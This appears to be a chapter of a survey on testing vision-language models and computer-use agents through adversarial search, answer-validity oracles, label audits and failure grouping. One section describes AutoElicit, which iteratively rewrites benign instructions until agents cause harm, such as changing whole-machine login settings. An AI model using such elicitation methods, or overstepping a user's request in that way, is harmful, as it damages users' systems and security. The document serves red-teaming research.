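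The design called for 4,800 searches, covering four models, four types of scene, three settings (image only, text only and joint) and 100 photographs per scene type. Fewer were run, because a photograph qualified only if the model reached an overlap of at least 0.5 on the unaltered version. Among photographs with one object, 95 qualified for Qwen3-VL and 32 for InternVL3.5. If a poor match or an empty answer counts as a failure, image changes alone made Qwen3-VL fail on 5% of its qualifying photographs and InternVL3.5 on 78%. Text changes alone made them fail on 94% and 88%, respectively.

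Changing the image and text together rarely caused significantly more failures than changing the text alone, but it caused failures with smaller text edits in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene. A tester who varies only one input at a time could therefore overestimate how much damage a model tolerates when the photograph is slightly blurred and the question is slightly garbled.

The definition of failure can affect the results more than the search does. On scenes with several kinds of object, the joint search made Kimi-VL fail on 16% of photographs when only bad or missing boxes counted, and on 92% when output in the wrong format also counted. A developer might fix the formatting without improving the model's vision.

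Weissl and colleagues asked crowd workers to do the same task on 144 of the altered inputs. The workers found the image and instructions clear enough in 60% to 76% of assessments, depending on which model the search had targeted. They often disagreed about which inputs were clear. On inputs they accepted, their boxes had an average overlap of 0.47 to 0.54 with the correct ones, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. The workers' average was close to the 0.5 that the models had to reach before the inputs were altered, so some of the altered inputs were probably hard for anyone.

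### Harmless instructions that lead to harm

A computer-use agent is a multimodal model that reads screenshots and operates a computer by clicking and typing. When it fails, it can delete files or change security settings as well as give wrong answers. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoElicit, which searches for ordinary instructions that lead such agents to do damage. In one example, a user asks for an account with restricted access, and the agent changes the login settings for the whole machine, which makes the machine easier to attack.

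The search begins with harmless tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday jobs on a simulated desktop. A language model looks at a task and its starting screen, proposes a plausible harm, and makes a small change to the instruction that might cause it, such as leaving out a detail. Other language models rate the proposal. The team kept 361 of these proposals as seeds, based on 66 tasks, and the process cost a few hundred dollars.

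AutoElicit then runs two nested loops. In the outer loop, the agent carries out the instruction on the simulated desktop. One model summarises what the agent did, and another judges whether the agent caused harm. If it didn't, a language model uses the record of the attempt to rewrite the instruction, and the agent tries again, up to ten times per seed. The inner loop checks each rewritten instruction before the agent receives it. The instruction must resemble something a user might type, have a realistic safe interpretation and contain no request for the harm. If it fails the check, the language model revises it. These rules make the instructions plausible, but the search doesn't measure how often users would write them.

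The score is also limited to cases where the agent deliberately took a harmful step, which Jones and colleagues usually judge from its written reasoning. They exclude accidents, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save". A tester who wanted to know how often the agent loses files for any reason would need a broader score.

AutoElicit reported harm from Claude Haiku 4.5 on up to 72.5% of seeds involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. The team tried only 120 seeds on Claude Opus 4.5, because Opus cost five times as much to run as Haiku, and reported harm on about 86% of them. Between 69% and 86% of the harmful results required at least one rewrite after the agent had tried the original seed.

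For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues counted only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs. That is weak evidence that a task is safe. A task that causes harm one time in five would pass this check about a third of the time, and the search would then give it up to ten more chances to cause harm. Some successes may therefore be due more to the extra attempts than to the new wording.

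Three researchers checked cases in which the automatic evaluator had reported harm, and a majority of them agreed with it 79.5% of the time. Agreement was lower for Opus 4.5 on the operating-system seeds that had caused Haiku's most severe harms. With GPT-5 rewriting the instructions, the evaluator reported harm on 93% of these seeds, and people confirmed it on 57%. On the equivalent seeds for several applications, the evaluator reported harm on 90% and people confirmed it on 80%. People also agreed with 98% of the 50 harmless verdicts they checked, so the evaluator rarely missed harm.

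The team then tested 117 instructions that people had confirmed as successes on seven other agents, three times each, without further search. The share of instructions that caused harm at least once ranged from 35.0% for EvoCUA-32B to 53.8% for OpenCUA-72B. Several agents therefore share many of the weaknesses, although the instructions work less often on agents that the search did not target.

### Pop-ups and lost connections

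A tester can also interrupt an agent the way computers interrupt people every day, usually with a fixed list of disturbances and no search. Early collections had limited realism. *GUI-Robust* (2025) covered seven types of anomaly, but it used recorded screens and accepted only one sequence of actions for each task, so an agent that recovered by another route would get no credit. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used working Android apps instead and interrupted agents with permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts, which substantially reduced the agents' performance.

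In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran each task once in a clean version and in six disturbed ones. The best model, o4-mini, passed 61% of the checkpoints on the clean sites, 54% when about a third of its actions failed at random, and 50% when pop-ups appeared. It passed 34% when some buttons silently began to require a double click. People passed every checkpoint in every version, so the disturbances had not made the tasks impossible. Pop-ups also changed the ranking of the eight models, moving GPT-5.2 from fourth on the clean sites to sixth.

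A benchmark can also include disturbances that no agent could overcome. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu et al., 2026) applied nine disturbances to OSWorld's 369 tasks. Pop-ups cut the success rate of the best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 24% to 10%, while losing the network connection cut it only to 22%. A login screen also cut it to 10%, but the agent did not know the password, so the sensible response would be to stop and report the problem. That response counts as a failure when the score is the number of tasks completed.

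*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of disturbances. It tested seven agents running on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, using 207 web and phone tasks and 42 disturbances, including delays, misleading buttons and incoming calls. The strongest agent completed 86% of its tasks on clean screens and 71% on disturbed ones. Timing disturbances reduced task completion the most, by 35% relative to clean screens, while changes in appearance reduced it by 16%. The disturbances also made agents less safe. Claude's computer-use agent avoided unsafe actions in 99% of clean runs and 79% of disturbed ones.

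Two phone agents each completed 40% of 35 tasks on clean screens. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed 26% and AppAgent 9%. The clean scores did not predict this difference, though it amounts to only about six tasks.

Wu and colleagues gave agents three attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt worked. An agent that completes a task half the time would score about 88% on it by this rule, so the scores understate how often a user would see agents fail. Jones and colleagues' transfer test overstates the chance that a single run causes harm, because it counts an instruction as harmful if any of three runs caused harm.

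These benchmarks are better than an adaptive search for comparing agents, because every agent faces the same list of disturbances. Like the suites of image degradations, though, they don't weight each one by how often it occurs.

### Diversity and cost

The four search methods spend their budgets in different ways:

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Protection against repetition | Result of human check |
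|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Questions | Four rounds of training | Fixed list of abilities and styles | 7.75% of final questions unanswerable |
| Jain and colleagues | Questions | Training on 1,000 photographs | Reward for new content and wording | 75% agreement with the automatic marker on failures |
| Weissl and colleagues | Image, text or both | Up to 5,050 model runs per photograph | Separate search for each photograph | 60–76% of assessments found the input clear |
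| Jones and colleagues | Instructions | Up to 10 agent runs per seed | Varied seeds from 66 tasks | 79.5% of checked failures confirmed |

Training a question writer takes a lot of computation at first, but the tester can then use it on new photographs and other models with no further search. MoST needs no training but must search again for each photograph. The number of candidates it tries depends heavily on where the model is weak. With Nemotron, on scenes with several kinds of object, the text-only search finished within its first 50 candidates, whereas the image-only search averaged more than 1,300. AutoElicit makes far fewer attempts, but each one requires an agent to work through a whole task.

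None of the protections against repetition is complete. Xu and colleagues report that 91.5% of the trained generator's questions about each photograph were distinct, but this measure only excludes duplicates, and two differently worded questions can expose the same inability to count past five. MoST gives a separate result for every photograph, but hundreds of those results may share one cause, such as a misspelled object name. Finding such shared causes requires grouping the failures, as Tong and colleagues did with a language model.

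Making a search more varied can also lower its success rate. When Jain and colleagues increased the number of questions per photograph from one to four, the share of valid questions that the target got wrong fell from 49% to 43%, but the number of distinct skills tested rose from 78 to 137. The increase in skills is partly automatic, because the team counted a skill only if more than 20 questions tested it, and asking more questions brings more skills above that threshold. Even so, the search became more useful, as valid failures per photograph rose from about 0.4 to 1.4.

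### Why the success rate measures the searcher too

Xu and colleagues trained only the question generator, and the unchanged target model's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.5%. In the notation used earlier, training changed *v*, the probability of choosing each input, but not *f*, the probability that the model fails on it. The whole 21-point fall therefore measures how much the search improved.

Changing the searcher can have as large an effect as changing the model. Jain and colleagues tested the same three targets with a small and a larger questioner:

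| Target | Failures with 3B questioner | Failures with 7B questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4% | 39.0% |

The larger questioner found more failures in every target and reversed the order of the 3B and 7B targets. The differences between those two are only about three percentage points, and another round of training might reverse the order again. But a tester who had run only one of these searches would not have known that the ranking depended on the questioner. Qwen3-VL-8B failed least with both questioners, which is better evidence because the gap was much larger.

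*FATE-VLA* (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its guided search raised the failure rate by up to 29.7% over random testing of the same models.

A model's measured failure rate also depends on the test, and can vary widely even when the same generator writes the questions. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 34.5% of their trained generator's questions wrong in one test and 16.1% in another, though both tests used COCO photographs and human marking.

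The share of seeds a search breaks also depends on its budget, the number of attempts it can make on each seed. If each attempt on a seed has an independent chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 2%, ten attempts would break 18% of seeds. Even with *p* = 0.1%, a search that made 5,050 attempts and chose its candidates blindly would break more than 99%. Attempts in real searches aren't independent, and a good search improves as it goes, which strengthens the effect of budget. A result such as "the search broke 90% of photographs" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed per photograph.

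The budget also affects how much a tester can learn from a search that finds nothing. MoST's image-only searches on Qwen3-VL rarely succeeded for photographs with one object, despite averaging about 4,500 model runs, close to the maximum. This is fairly strong evidence that the model withstands those particular kinds of damage, whereas five failed attempts would have shown very little. A weak searcher can also make a model look safer than it is. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 23.5% of questions about user interfaces with Jain and colleagues' small questioner, and on 50% with the larger one.

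Inputs found by searching against one model are a poor basis for comparing it with others. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the target kept failing more often as the generator's training continued, but three other models began to fail less often after about the fourth round, as the generator specialised in the target's weaknesses. A tester who wants to compare two models can generate the inputs against a third model and give both the same set, though a model closely related to the third may be at a disadvantage. Another option is to run a separate search against each model with the same searcher and budget, but Weissl and colleagues caution that the same settings may not suit every model equally well.

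For any of these uses, the tester should report how many failures the search had found after 10, 100 and 1,000 runs. To estimate a failure rate by reweighting the results, the tester would also need to know how likely the search was to choose each candidate. Those probabilities are hard to reconstruct after a MoST search because each generation depends on the one before.

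## Confirming that a failure belongs to the model

A search program flags a candidate failure when the model's answer changes. Suppose the allergen assistant finds sesame in the original photograph of a jar and gives a different answer for a variant. The new answer may not be a mistake. If the program added a price sticker that covers the word "sesame", the right answer has changed too. If it added so much blur that nobody could read the label, the question has no right answer. And if the assistant said "tahini", its answer is still correct, since tahini is sesame paste.

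Rewording the question can also change the right answer. "Does this contain nuts?" and "Does this contain peanuts?" differ by a few letters but have different answers for a jar of almond butter. Before counting a candidate as a failure, the tester has to establish the right answer to the altered input.

### Test images that changed their labels

Testers of image classifiers had this problem before VLMs were common. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five programs that generate test images. Each program produced images of one thing, such as the digit 5 or a pizza, that a classifier labelled as something else. They then asked 220 crowd workers what the images showed, with two workers per image.

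An input is valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid input can still be unrealistic. For example, a heavily edited picture of a dog can look very strange but still be recognisable as a dog.

Many valid images no longer matched their original labels. For photographs of house numbers, an average of only 38% did. Sinvad, a program that alters an image's compressed representation inside a generative network, was among the worst. Workers judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. A classifier would be right to answer "1" if Sinvad had turned a 5 into a convincing 1.

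Two automatic validity checks, which measured how closely an image resembled the classifier's training data, agreed with the workers 78% of the time. They rejected many noisy handwritten digits that people could read, and accepted every generated photograph, including some that people saw as meaningless patches. Neither checked whether the label had changed. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) later reached an average accuracy of 97% by combining several measures of image similarity with some human labelling.

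### How VLTest makes and filters variants

The right answer for a VLM depends on the image and the text together, so checking each separately isn't enough. *VLTest* is a testing method designed for this problem. Its experiments cover three tasks: deciding whether a caption matches a photograph, deciding whether a statement about two photographs is true, and answering a question about a photograph.

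The image generator shrinks the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels. An encoder then turns it into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each labelled with one of 8,192 "visual words". The generator replaces each of the 15 most frequent visual words in the image with another wherever it occurs, then decodes the grid back into a picture. The picture changes more when the replacements are less similar to the original words.

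For the text, a paraphrasing model writes five versions of the sentence. A second model replaces up to five words in each, leaving names and numbers unchanged, and the generator keeps the results closest in meaning to the original.

Three filters then remove variants that have probably changed the right answer. The text filter requires the original sentence and the new one to imply each other, according to a language model trained to judge this. The image filter requires the new image's embedding to stay close to the original's. The pair filter, which applies only to some tasks, checks how well the image and text match. If the original caption was correct, the variant must keep at least 95% of the original matching score.

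Before filtering, about 79% of text variants and 87% of image variants had the same correct answer as the original. Each filter removed 70% to 77% of the variants whose correct answer had changed, but also removed 9% to 16% of the rest.

### Fixing the right answer before seeing the output

Some bad variants pass the filters, so an automatic oracle checks every candidate. It uses a VLM judge, Llama-4-Maverick, which is from a different family than the models under test. The judge works in two separate calls.

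In the first call, the judge receives the original input, its known answer and the altered input, but not the tested model's output. It returns one of four verdicts: the known answer still holds, the answer has changed, the altered input is meaningless, or the judge cannot tell. In the second call, the judge also receives the output and decides whether it correctly answers the altered input. The oracle confirms a failure only if the known answer still holds and the output is wrong.

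Withholding the output from the first call prevents a plausible wrong answer from influencing how the judge interprets the picture. Giving the judge the known answer also makes its task easier, because checking whether "brown" still applies is simpler than naming the colour. However, the judge may accept too readily that the known answer holds, and human checkers found changed answers that it had missed.

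Commercial models' answers can vary between runs, so the researchers ran these models five more times on the original and five more on the candidate. They confirmed a failure only if at least three of the five new answers were right on the original and at least three were wrong on the candidate.

### Four matched inputs

When the image and the question have both changed, a wrong answer could come from either change or from the combination. *VLTest* therefore compares four inputs. In one example, the image edit shifted the shading of some donuts, and the model gave these answers:

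| | "What color are the donuts?" | "Which color do these donuts have?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Brown | Brown |
| Image with altered shading | Brown | Yellow |

The edit affected what the question asks about, so "yellow" might have been a fair answer. The judge first decided that "brown" was still correct for the altered image and new wording together, then that "yellow" was wrong. It also had to confirm that "brown" was correct for each change alone. Given these four results, *VLTest* calls this an attributed joint failure, meaning that the model handles each change alone but not both together. A tester who made only one of the changes would have missed this failure.

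For a fair comparison, the four inputs must differ only in the intended ways. Encoding and decoding an image can alter its colours or small details, so the original image goes through the same process as the others. This reconstruction changed the right answer for 2% to 6% of the sampled inputs, and the researchers excluded those. They also excluded any original that the model under test got wrong.

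### What the checks rejected

The main experiment paired each of the three tasks with two models and used 100 originals for each of the six pairs. The search produced 148,314 candidates:

| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| Right answer had changed | 21,961 | 14.8% |
| Input invalid, or judge undecided | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| Output correct in other words | 2,053 | 1.4% |

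The oracle confirmed the largest share of candidates when only the image had changed, at 86% to 92%, compared with 77% to 87% when only the text had changed and 75% to 83% when both had. Text changes were least reliable for statements about two photographs, because many of these depend on a number or a word like "all", and a small rewording can make a true statement false. When both the image and the text had changed, counting every changed answer as a failure would have overstated the number of failures by 20% to 33%, depending on the model and task.

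The four-cell check was stricter and rejected 22.5% of the 110,152 joint candidates. Problems with the joint input itself accounted for 19.7 of those 22.5 percentage points. In 8.3% of joint candidates, the two changes together altered the right answer although neither did alone. For example, an edit might make a blue tennis court slightly greener while the caption changes from "blue" to "deep blue". The caption might stay true after either change alone but become false after both.

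The other two changed inputs accounted for only 2.8 points of the rejections, partly because the search first combined changes that the model had already handled correctly one at a time. In 2.8% of joint candidates, the judge gave contradictory verdicts. It accepted that the known answer still held for a single change but then marked an output matching that answer as wrong, so these rejections don't show that the model failed on one change alone.

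To test the oracle, nine graduate students labelled a sample of its verdicts. Two students labelled each input independently, a third settled disagreements, and all of them chose the right answer before seeing the model's output. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures reported by the main version of *VLTest*, depending on the task and type of failure, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked. The samples were small, so the estimates are imprecise. For joint failures on caption matching, the estimate was 92.3%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 98%. Up to about one in ten confirmed failures is probably a mistake, and any failure rate later calculated from them has to account for this.

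### Additive and interaction failures

A joint failure can arise in two ways. Each change may push the model part of the way towards a wrong answer, so that together they are enough to cause one. Or the combination may have an effect that the separate changes don't predict. *VLTest* distinguishes the two cases using the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers.

For each of the four inputs, the margin is:

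margin = log *p*(best accepted answer) − log *p*(wrong answer given to the joint input)

In the donut example, this compares "brown" with "yellow". A positive margin means that the model prefers "brown". If the effects of the two changes simply add up, the margin for the joint input should be:

predicted margin = margin(image changed) + margin(text changed) − margin(original)

Suppose the original margin is 3 and each change alone lowers it to 1. The predicted joint margin is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the model is predicted to answer "yellow", and the failure is additive. If each change alone lowers the margin only to 2, the predicted joint margin is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The model is then predicted to answer "brown", so if it answers "yellow", the failure is an interaction.

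Of the 84,768 joint failures that the researchers could classify, 16.5% were interactions and the rest were additive, though additive failures are still real failures. The share of interactions ranged from 13.8% to 22.6% across the six main pairs of task and model, the only pairs analysed. In most cases, the model favoured the wrong answer less strongly than predicted, which suggests that the two changes usually offset each other slightly. The analysis requires output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

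### What VLTest leaves out

At 256 by 256 pixels, the small print on most food labels would be unreadable, so this image generator is unsuitable for testing the allergen assistant. The researchers warn that results may differ for high-resolution or text-heavy images. Phone cameras also don't replace visual words. The oracle checks whether an input is valid, but not whether a user would plausibly send it.

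The choice of models also limits the results. The main experiment used small models fine-tuned for each task, including BLIP and ViLT. The researchers also tested four general-purpose models (Qwen3-VL in two sizes, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), all much older than the strongest models of late 2026. *VLTest* found 112 to 250 attributed joint failures per 1,000 joint tests of these four models. For the commercial models, the researchers sampled only 50 originals per task and ran far fewer tests, and some differences between search methods on these models are based on about a dozen failures.

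Like other search results, these counts are not failure rates. The main experiment's 85,390 attributed joint failures came from only 600 originals, about 142 per original. The search also misses one kind of failure, because it flags only outputs that differ from the known answer. If an edit turns the donuts yellow and the model still answers "brown", the model is wrong, but its output matches the known answer and never becomes a candidate.

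### When the trusted answer is wrong

All these checks compare a variant with an original whose answer the tester trusts, but that answer may be wrong. For its question-answering task, *VLTest* used VQA v2, a public set of photographs and questions. Each question has ten human answers, and the most common one counts as the official answer. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. A disputed answer may be wrong, the question may be vague, or people may have used different words for the same thing, such as "couch" and "sofa".

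In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer. Among the questions that a single VLM failed, the median share with a disputed answer was 44%. Among those that all six tested VLMs failed, it was 66%.

All six models failed 134 questions per 1,000, and about 88 of those 134 had disputed answers. The share of questions that all six failed was nearly half among disputed questions but only about 6% among the others. A tester who kept the 134 as a set of hard questions would mostly have questions on which people disagree. More lenient scoring didn't solve this problem. When Guo accepted any answer that at least three people had given, 77% of the questions that all six models failed were disputed.

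Disagreement does not prove that a label is wrong, but verified label errors show a similar pattern. A careful relabelling of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers failed, 61% were mislabelled. That group contained about a fifth of all mislabelled images but less than 2% of correctly labelled ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that such errors also spread to test sets built from ImageNet, at 1.7 to 5.8 times the original rate.

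Wrong labels can hide failures as well as create them. POPE, a widely used test of whether VLMs report objects that aren't there, asks questions such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked its labels in *RePOPE*. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. For questions labeled "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. A later audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimated that nearly 10% of POPE questions have a wrong or ambiguous label, compared with the roughly 15% implied by Neuhaus and Hein's figures.

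Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions. On the version of POPE that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, the number of objects that InternVL2.5-26B appeared to miss fell from 98 to 9, while its false reports of objects rose from 60 to 111. Under the old labels, the model lost marks for not reporting some absent objects and gained marks for reporting others. Across all three versions of POPE, it fell from first to tenth of 17 models. For the allergen assistant, errors like these would overstate the number of missed allergens and understate the number of false alarms.

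Checking only the failures for bad labels introduces a bias. Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because an earlier model had failed on them. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only labels for objects that people had found in the image raised it from 64.3% to 65.3% on a slightly smaller set. This stricter scoring also removed credit for answers that had matched a wrong label.

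*VLTest* is partly protected against wrong labels because it starts only from inputs that the model answers correctly. A wrong reference answer gets through only if the model makes the same mistake. Human checking before release may also help. In AdVQA, a set of questions that had fooled earlier models, 10.5% of answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo suggests this is because AdVQA's builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid, though this explanation came after the result.

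### What people can answer

Human checkers can also misjudge an input, depending on how they view it. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave people 960 image questions from ten public tests under four viewing conditions. They reduced each question to two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The 100 online participants in the main study scored as follows:

| Viewing condition | Accuracy | Share of questions answered unanimously |
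|---|---|---|
| Image for 0.08 seconds, question afterwards | 66.9% | 21.6% |
| Question first, image for 0.08 seconds | 68.7% | 24.2% |
| Image without time limit, question afterwards | 75.8% | 34.6% |
| Question first, image without time limit | 81.0% | 44.8% |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 did better than people who had only glimpsed the image, but only six did better than people in the best condition. Calling a question "easy for humans" therefore means little without the viewing conditions, which test builders rarely state. In 101 reports on image-question tests, Kang and colleagues found that 52 gave no human score and only one mentioned a time limit.

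Even in the best condition, people missed questions that models answered correctly. On V\*, a test that requires finding small details in large images, people scored 60.6%, compared with a published human score of almost 99%. Participants couldn't zoom in, and some details were probably too small to see on their screens. All 11 of the stronger models that read the image along with the question correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right. Nine of those questions came from V\*.

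For the allergen assistant, this could make a human oracle unreliable on the labels that are hardest to read. A checker who sees a shrunken photograph might reject it as illegible, even though the assistant received the full-resolution version and could read the sesame entry. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, setting no time limit, and letting them zoom or view the full-resolution image when details matter. Recording why people disagree with the expected answer also helps. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) did this by having four people solve each question and separating human mistakes from ambiguous wording. If several checkers can't read the label even when zoomed in, the tester can keep the photograph and change the expected answer, so that the assistant passes if it tells the shopper it can't read the label.

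## Grouping failures and finding their causes

Suppose the tester of the allergen assistant has 200 confirmed failures, and 120 of them involve jars. That count alone doesn't show that the assistant has trouble with jars. If 60% of the test photographs showed jars, it failed on jars at the same rate as on the other photographs. Even if it failed on jars more often, the curved surface may not be the cause. If the jars had smaller print than the packets, the cause may be the print.

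To identify a failure mode from such failures, the tester groups similar ones, describes each group, makes new inputs that fit the description, and checks whether the model fails on them more often than on matched controls. For jars, the tester could use 100 new photographs of jars and 100 of flat packets, with the same print size and lighting. If the assistant misses an allergen on 18 of the jars and 6 of the packets, the description has some support.

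A tester who skips the last step can't tell whether a description is right, because the original cluster contains only failures and would make almost any description look right. Testing many descriptions also raises the risk of a false discovery, because about one in 20 wrong descriptions will pass a test at the usual 5% significance level.

### Naming patterns with a language model

Tong and colleagues automated most of this process in 2023 with MultiMon, a system whose results appear in the first section. MultiMon doesn't need correct answers to start from. Many image generators at the time used CLIP's text encoder to turn a request into an embedding before generating an image. If two sentences with different meanings have almost the same embedding, the generator will produce much the same picture for both, so at least one must be wrong.

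MultiMon compared every pair of sentences in a collection of captions. It used a second text encoder to exclude pairs with similar meanings. From the rest, it kept the 150 pairs that CLIP represented most alike, and then used GPT-4 to find patterns in them. Across two collections, GPT-4 identified 14 patterns, including failures to encode negation, quantity, position, time, and who did what to whom.

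GPT-4 also wrote 82 new pairs for each pattern. For 12 of the 14 patterns, CLIP gave both items in at least half the new pairs nearly identical embeddings. When the researchers asked language models to name CLIP's weaknesses without showing them any pairs, the models named only two of the 14 patterns, so GPT-4 was not just repeating information about CLIP from its training data.

The baseline mentioned in the first section was identical to MultiMon except that it started from random pairs of captions. Two of the researchers judged the resulting pictures without knowing which version had produced each pair. The generators made errors much more often on MultiMon's pairs, which supports the method as a whole. But the study had no separate control for each of the 14 descriptions, so some may be much weaker than others.

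Tong and colleagues also tried 27 inputs on DeepFloyd, a generator with a different text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is not public. About 70% of the inputs produced errors on each. These inputs had illustrated other generators' errors in the figures of an earlier draft, so a typical MultiMon pair would probably transfer less often. When they ran the whole process on DeepFloyd's encoder, they found eight failure patterns, including one with ambiguous pronouns that CLIP did not share.

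### Finding weak groups in labelled data

A tester with a large set of photographs and known answers can search for groups of photographs on which the model does unusually badly, which researchers call slice discovery. In a well-known example, some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain yet.

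*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first converts each image into an embedding that can be compared directly with text. It then clusters images that have similar embeddings, similar correct answers and similar model predictions, which separates groups of errors from groups of successes. Finally, it finds words whose embeddings match each cluster.

The team tested Domino on 1,235 setups, each with a model that was weak on a known group. The group could be rare in the training data, lack a feature that usually accompanied the right answer, or contain many wrong labels. Domino found the group in 36% of setups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. It missed most groups, even though each had a simple name and the model was known to be weak on it.

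People can also misread the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups of photographs that an object detector had mostly got wrong. The groups came from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot. For comparison, the researchers also showed random samples of the detector's errors. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the detector was weak. For each one, the researchers collected up to 40 matching photographs and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 100 photographs of the same type of object.

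Descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot were correct more often than those based on random errors. But different people often described the same group differently, and the number of photographs in a group that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct. For example, twenty missed stop signs may all be in snow, even though the detector finds hundreds of other stop signs in snow. *SemSlicer*, a tool from *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), addresses this problem by starting with a written criterion, such as "stop signs in snow", and trying to find every example that meets it.

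Later methods rely less on clustering embeddings, which mix many features. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a shift towards labelling each input's attributes before grouping the inputs. *GH-ESD* (2025) combines a language model's guesses about likely failures with descriptions of regions in the images, then tests the resulting hypotheses statistically.

*Symbal* (2026) applies the idea to captions written by multimodal models. It looks for an error that recurs with a particular visual feature, such as an assistant mentioning nuts whenever a packet shows a bowl of muesli. It needs only the images and captions, so a tester can use it on a commercial model. It correctly identified the error in 63.8% of 420 test datasets, nearly four times the rate of the closest alternative.

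Jain and colleagues, whose question-writing model an earlier section covered, group questions by skill. A VLM looks at each valid question and its image and lists the skills needed to answer. A program merges near-duplicates and clusters the skills, and a language model names the clusters and sorts them into broader categories. The results show which skills the questions tested, but not which ones caused failures. Questions typically needed about three skills, and a model that failed a question may have lacked only one of them. To find out which one, the tester would need to compare otherwise similar questions with and without each skill. Very broad labels are even less useful. Visual perception was the largest source of errors on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, but that category could cover small print, curved labels and much else.

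### Removing the image

Even a careful comparison of jars and packets can leave the cause uncertain, because they differ in more than shape. A more direct test is to soak the label off a jar that the assistant misread, photograph the label flat and ask again. If the assistant now finds the sesame, something about the label's position on the jar caused the error.

Testers can apply the same logic to an apparent success by deleting the image. If the model still answers correctly, it did not need the image for that question. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way on medical questions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

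The questions came from two medical journals, NEJM (743 questions) and JAMA (1,141). Each question combined a short description of a patient with at least one image. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With five options per question, random guessing would score 20%. The table shows accuracy with and without images for five of the six models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, scored much lower on both journals' questions.

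| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% → 68% | 87% → 83% | 66% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% → 65% | 85% → 75% | 67% → 37% |
| o3 | 81% → 67% | 85% → 83% | 62% → 38% |
| o4-mini | 76% → 66% | 80% → 78% | 59% → 34% |
| GPT-4o | 67% → 37% | 70% → 69% | 46% → 3% |

Most answers to the JAMA questions evidently didn't depend on the image. On the 175 selected questions, four models did much better than chance without the image, perhaps because they had memorised published questions or knew which diagnoses are common. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want. Because accuracy alone makes the most cautious model look the worst, testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

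The prompt also affects whether a model points out a problem with the image. Gu and colleagues told the models to reply only with one of the options, which discourages them from saying that the image is missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction by giving the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with blank or unrelated images. The model answered as if the image supported the question 45% of the time without the instruction, and 90% of the time when told to answer directly.

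### Changing the options and swapping the image

Gu and colleagues then shuffled the answer options in the 175 questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 38% to 32% and o3's fell by a similar amount, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had relied on the position of the options. With images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, which they say may be chance. GPT-5's fall may be chance too, since it amounts to ten questions, compared with eight for the rise.

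Replacing the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions had a much larger effect. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 38% to 20%, the chance rate, which suggests that it had been getting clues from the original set of options. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, because the new options had nothing to do with the picture and were easy to rule out.

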